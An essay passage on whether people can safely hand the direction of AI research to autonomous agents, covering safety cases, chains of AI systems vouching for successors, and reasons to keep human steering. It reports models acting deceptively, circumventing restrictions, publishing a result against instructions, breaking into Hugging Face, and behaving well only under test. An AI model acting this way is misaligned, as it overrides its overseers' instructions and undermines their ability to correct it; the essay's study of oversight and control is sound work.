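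The proof also weakens when the rewards differ. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, a switch from asking to acting can lower the person's total reward by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later steps count. The grid experiment used γ = 0.99, which makes the possible loss 400κ, so small differences can matter a great deal in a long project. Designers also have to specify the unsafe actions in advance. An agent that hasn't realised its flip rate doesn't account for valid corrections has no reason to ask about them. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI* describes a second framework by the same two researchers, in which pools of human or AI supervisors oversee a model they don't fully trust.

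OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, places the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue training. OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue reinforcement learning on any leading model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

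A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review these documents. Another staff member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the argument.

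Giving each reviewer a veto is a stronger check than a majority vote, but all these reviewers work for the company that wants the run to succeed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the plan would be a large improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but he isn't sure it would be enough.

OpenAI's guidelines govern whether training may continue, not whether people may stop directing research, but a laboratory could apply the same burden of proof to each permission it gives an agent. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that a safety case concerns use in a given context. A safety case for letting agents choose experiments on small models therefore wouldn't cover experiments on the next frontier model.

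| Proposal | Evidence required | Who judges it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy earned by performance | A good record with fewer permissions | The organisation that runs the agent | New permissions bring new kinds of work |
| Clymer's two conditions | Agents more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace | The developer, perhaps with an AI adviser | An agent may behave well only in tests |
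| Overman and Bayati's game | Rewards that make asking worthwhile when a step is risky | The designer beforehand, then the agent at each step | Nobody may have listed the relevant risk |
| OpenAI's safety cases | A written argument about alignment, containment and monitoring | Senior leaders, each with a veto | The reviewers work for the developer |

All four require people to judge at the outset what counts as enough evidence. They differ mainly in how often people can revise that judgement. With staged permissions and safety cases, people revisit it at every stage or run, while under Clymer's handover they might make it only once.

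### When each generation vouches for the next

After such a handover, the first AI system could build and check a somewhat more capable successor, which would do the same for the next one. The first system therefore wouldn't need to solve every remaining problem, and people would judge only that system directly.

If each of ten steps independently has a 0.95 probability of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To be 95% confident in the whole chain, a developer would need each step to be about 99.5% reliable. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

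| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance that all are sound |
|---|---|
| Each is sound with probability 95%, independently | 60% |
| The same, but an outside check finds and repairs 80% of the failures | 90% |
| Reliability falls by one point per step, from 95% to 86% | 37% |
| One shared cause, with a 5% chance of being present, would spoil every step | 95% |

Repair helps most, provided that whoever does it can still recognise a fault in a more capable system. The last row is less reassuring than it looks because, if the shared cause is present, every generation has the same flaw and none is likely to report it. The 37% may be the more realistic warning, since each generation has to judge a more capable successor.

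In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, one critic challenges the first step, doubting that people could train an AI system to give them good arguments about alignment if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones. The critic imagines a funding body that believes advanced AI is far away and runs a contest for essays on what it has got wrong. The judges keep giving the prize to whoever reassures them, so an AI system trained on their decisions would learn to be reassuring.

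Clymer replies with an example in which no step is large. A faithful simulation of an expert doing three months of work creates one that can do six months, which creates one that can do twelve, and so on. Getting from three months to 32 years takes seven doublings, and if each has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all seven are is about 70%. He argues that errors needn't accumulate, because each generation can look for faults in the next and fix them. A varied population of simulations would help, since its members would go wrong in different ways. He compares this error correction to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the centre after a small push but falls out after a large one. He accepts that it is an open question whether AI alignment behaves like the ball.

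Another commenter objects that many safe parts don't necessarily make a safe whole, and that short-lived copies passing notes to each other can't always do what one expert could do working for longer. Clymer concedes that this way of building successors is probably inefficient and says he used it because it is simple to discuss. In practice, he expects people to train agents smarter than themselves, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and expects those agents to find safer methods later. Somebody would then have to show that good performance on checkable tasks carries over to advice that people can't check, which is another form of the critics' first question.

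The thread also covers what to do if a test catches a model planning to behave well only until it gets more responsibility. Training the model to pass the test may only teach it to hide such plans. One commenter suggests discarding the model, training another in a different way, and using the test only to choose between models. This is less likely to produce a model that fools the test, but a developer who tries enough versions may still end up with one.

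Newer models aren't always safer than their predecessors. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. People made that decision. In a chain of AI supervisors with no humans involved, the predecessor would have had to notice that the new model was less safe and refuse to pass on its role.

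In a chain that people might want to stop, each generation of AI systems must also pass on deference to people, and it could fail to do so even if it is excellent at research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes deference as a system's readiness to leave certain decisions to people, even when it believes it knows better. It suggests looking for a form of deference that stays stable as AI systems evolve and replicate.

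### Reasons for people to direct research anyway

Even if complete evidence showed that AI systems made fewer mistakes than people at every step, people would still have reasons to direct research, though some are weaker than they first seem.

The most common reason given for keeping human steering is that people should choose what is worth knowing. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that AutoDiscovery, a system for generating hypotheses, gave cancer researchers some that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense. It became much more useful once the researchers brought in what they knew. Better models might well close this gap, so on its own it justifies keeping people involved only for now. But choosing a question also means deciding whose problems matter. If a laboratory chooses to study a rare childhood cancer over a common skin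 complaint, a better system couldn't correct that choice the way it could correct a miscalculation. An AI system could ask patients and taxpayers what they want, perhaps more thoroughly than a funding committee does, and then propose a research programme. The priorities would still come from people, even if no scientist had picked the individual experiments.

Accountability is another reason to keep human steering. Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026), in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*, point out that a language model can't answer for the consequences of research, and argue that it therefore can't be an author. They also think human responsibility becomes more important as the systems get more powerful. One reply is that responsibility doesn't require approving every step. Al-Hashimi and Jennings used language models to draft and refine their article and took responsibility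 for its conclusions. A company could answer for its agents' research as a manufacturer answers for its machines.

That works only if it is clear who is accountable. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act assumes responsibilities can be divided between clearly separate roles, such as providing a model and deploying it. With autonomous agents, responsibility can be spread over so many parties that none has both the information and the power to prevent a failure. So accountability is a good reason to name a person who can stop a project and compensate those it harms, but a weaker reason to have that person approve each experiment.

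People may also want to understand research findings, not just have them. Understanding may hardly matter for a faster training program, as long as the tests pass. But in mathematics, or in the study of how a disease develops, an explanation people can follow is much of what they want. Chan and colleagues offer a partial answer by pointing to programming languages. Most programmers no longer write the basic instructions a processor runs, yet they can build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. The comparison is encouraging, but most research lacks the precise specification that a translator between programming languages has to meet.

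AI can also add to human understanding. Ai2 gives the example of a researcher who had an AI system test algorithms from his own published papers. It flagged an error in one of them. He investigated, agreed and asked the journal to retract the paper. If another AI had accepted the correction without him, the literature would have been just as accurate, but he wouldn't have learned where his reasoning went wrong. People who want to keep such understanding might have to fund it for its own sake, since they could no longer justify the expense as a way to catch errors.

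The last reason concerns power. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI research needs far fewer people, decisions about dangerous capabilities could pass to a handful of them, with few checks inside or outside the company. A project that needs 500 researchers depends on their cooperation, and any of them can object or resign. Most of that restraint is lost if the project needs only ten people and a large computing budget, even if the AI agents always obey and make no mistakes.

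Keeping a human in charge doesn't solve this problem, because that person could be the cause. Giving more people a say helps, for instance through outside auditors or governments that can set minimum levels of human involvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices" about the benefits and risks.

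By contrast, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues that on several plausible views, a way of making decisions should be judged by the quality of the decisions, not by whether people had democratic input. It also suggests a compromise in which people stay involved in the decisions they care about most. The essay is about handing over the long-term future, which is a much bigger step than letting agents run a laboratory. Its argument also depends on knowing that the AI's decisions would be better. If people can't verify that, keeping a say also helps protect them in case the decisions are worse.

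### Taking steering back

All this matters less if people can reverse a bad handover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small-scale reversal that year. The company gave a limited group of employees access to a model built to work alone for very long periods and monitored what happened. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems, but it also looked for ways around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. OpenAI paused access after seeing this behavior, which its existing tests hadn't revealed.

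The company then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks whole sessions, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

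When steering came back, people had a better view of the work and a way to interrupt it, but they didn't return to approving each action. The evidence that this was enough is modest, because OpenAI replayed only a small set of situations, graded the results itself and had only a few weeks of renewed use to draw on. Much also depended on the original arrangement, in which access was limited, people were watching, and OpenAI could switch the model off without stopping the rest of its research.

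Even so, it couldn't undo everything. The model had published one of its results on a public site against instructions. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was a harmless improvement to a training method, but a dangerous result would have spread in the same way.

Repairing one system didn't protect OpenAI from failures in others. After its agents broke into Hugging Face that July, the company concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August that OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter requirements slow model releases. A company that has less money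 or a rival close behind it might find the delay harder to accept.

Stopping an AI system does more harm when more people depend on it. *ARCHES* gives the example of an AI system that manages a city's electricity grid. If the system deferred to a single person who decided to shut it down, many people could suffer or die. Lives rarely depend on a research laboratory's AI agents, but a laboratory whose agents run forty linked projects could lose months of work if it stopped them all at once. Its staff might also have lost the skills to take over.

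A laboratory can test, before an emergency, whether people could still direct its research without its supervisor agents. It could switch the agents off for a week, with notice the first time and without notice later, and see whether people can work out from the records what each project was doing, which results to trust and what to run next. If they can't, the laboratory has already given up more control than its list of permissions shows.
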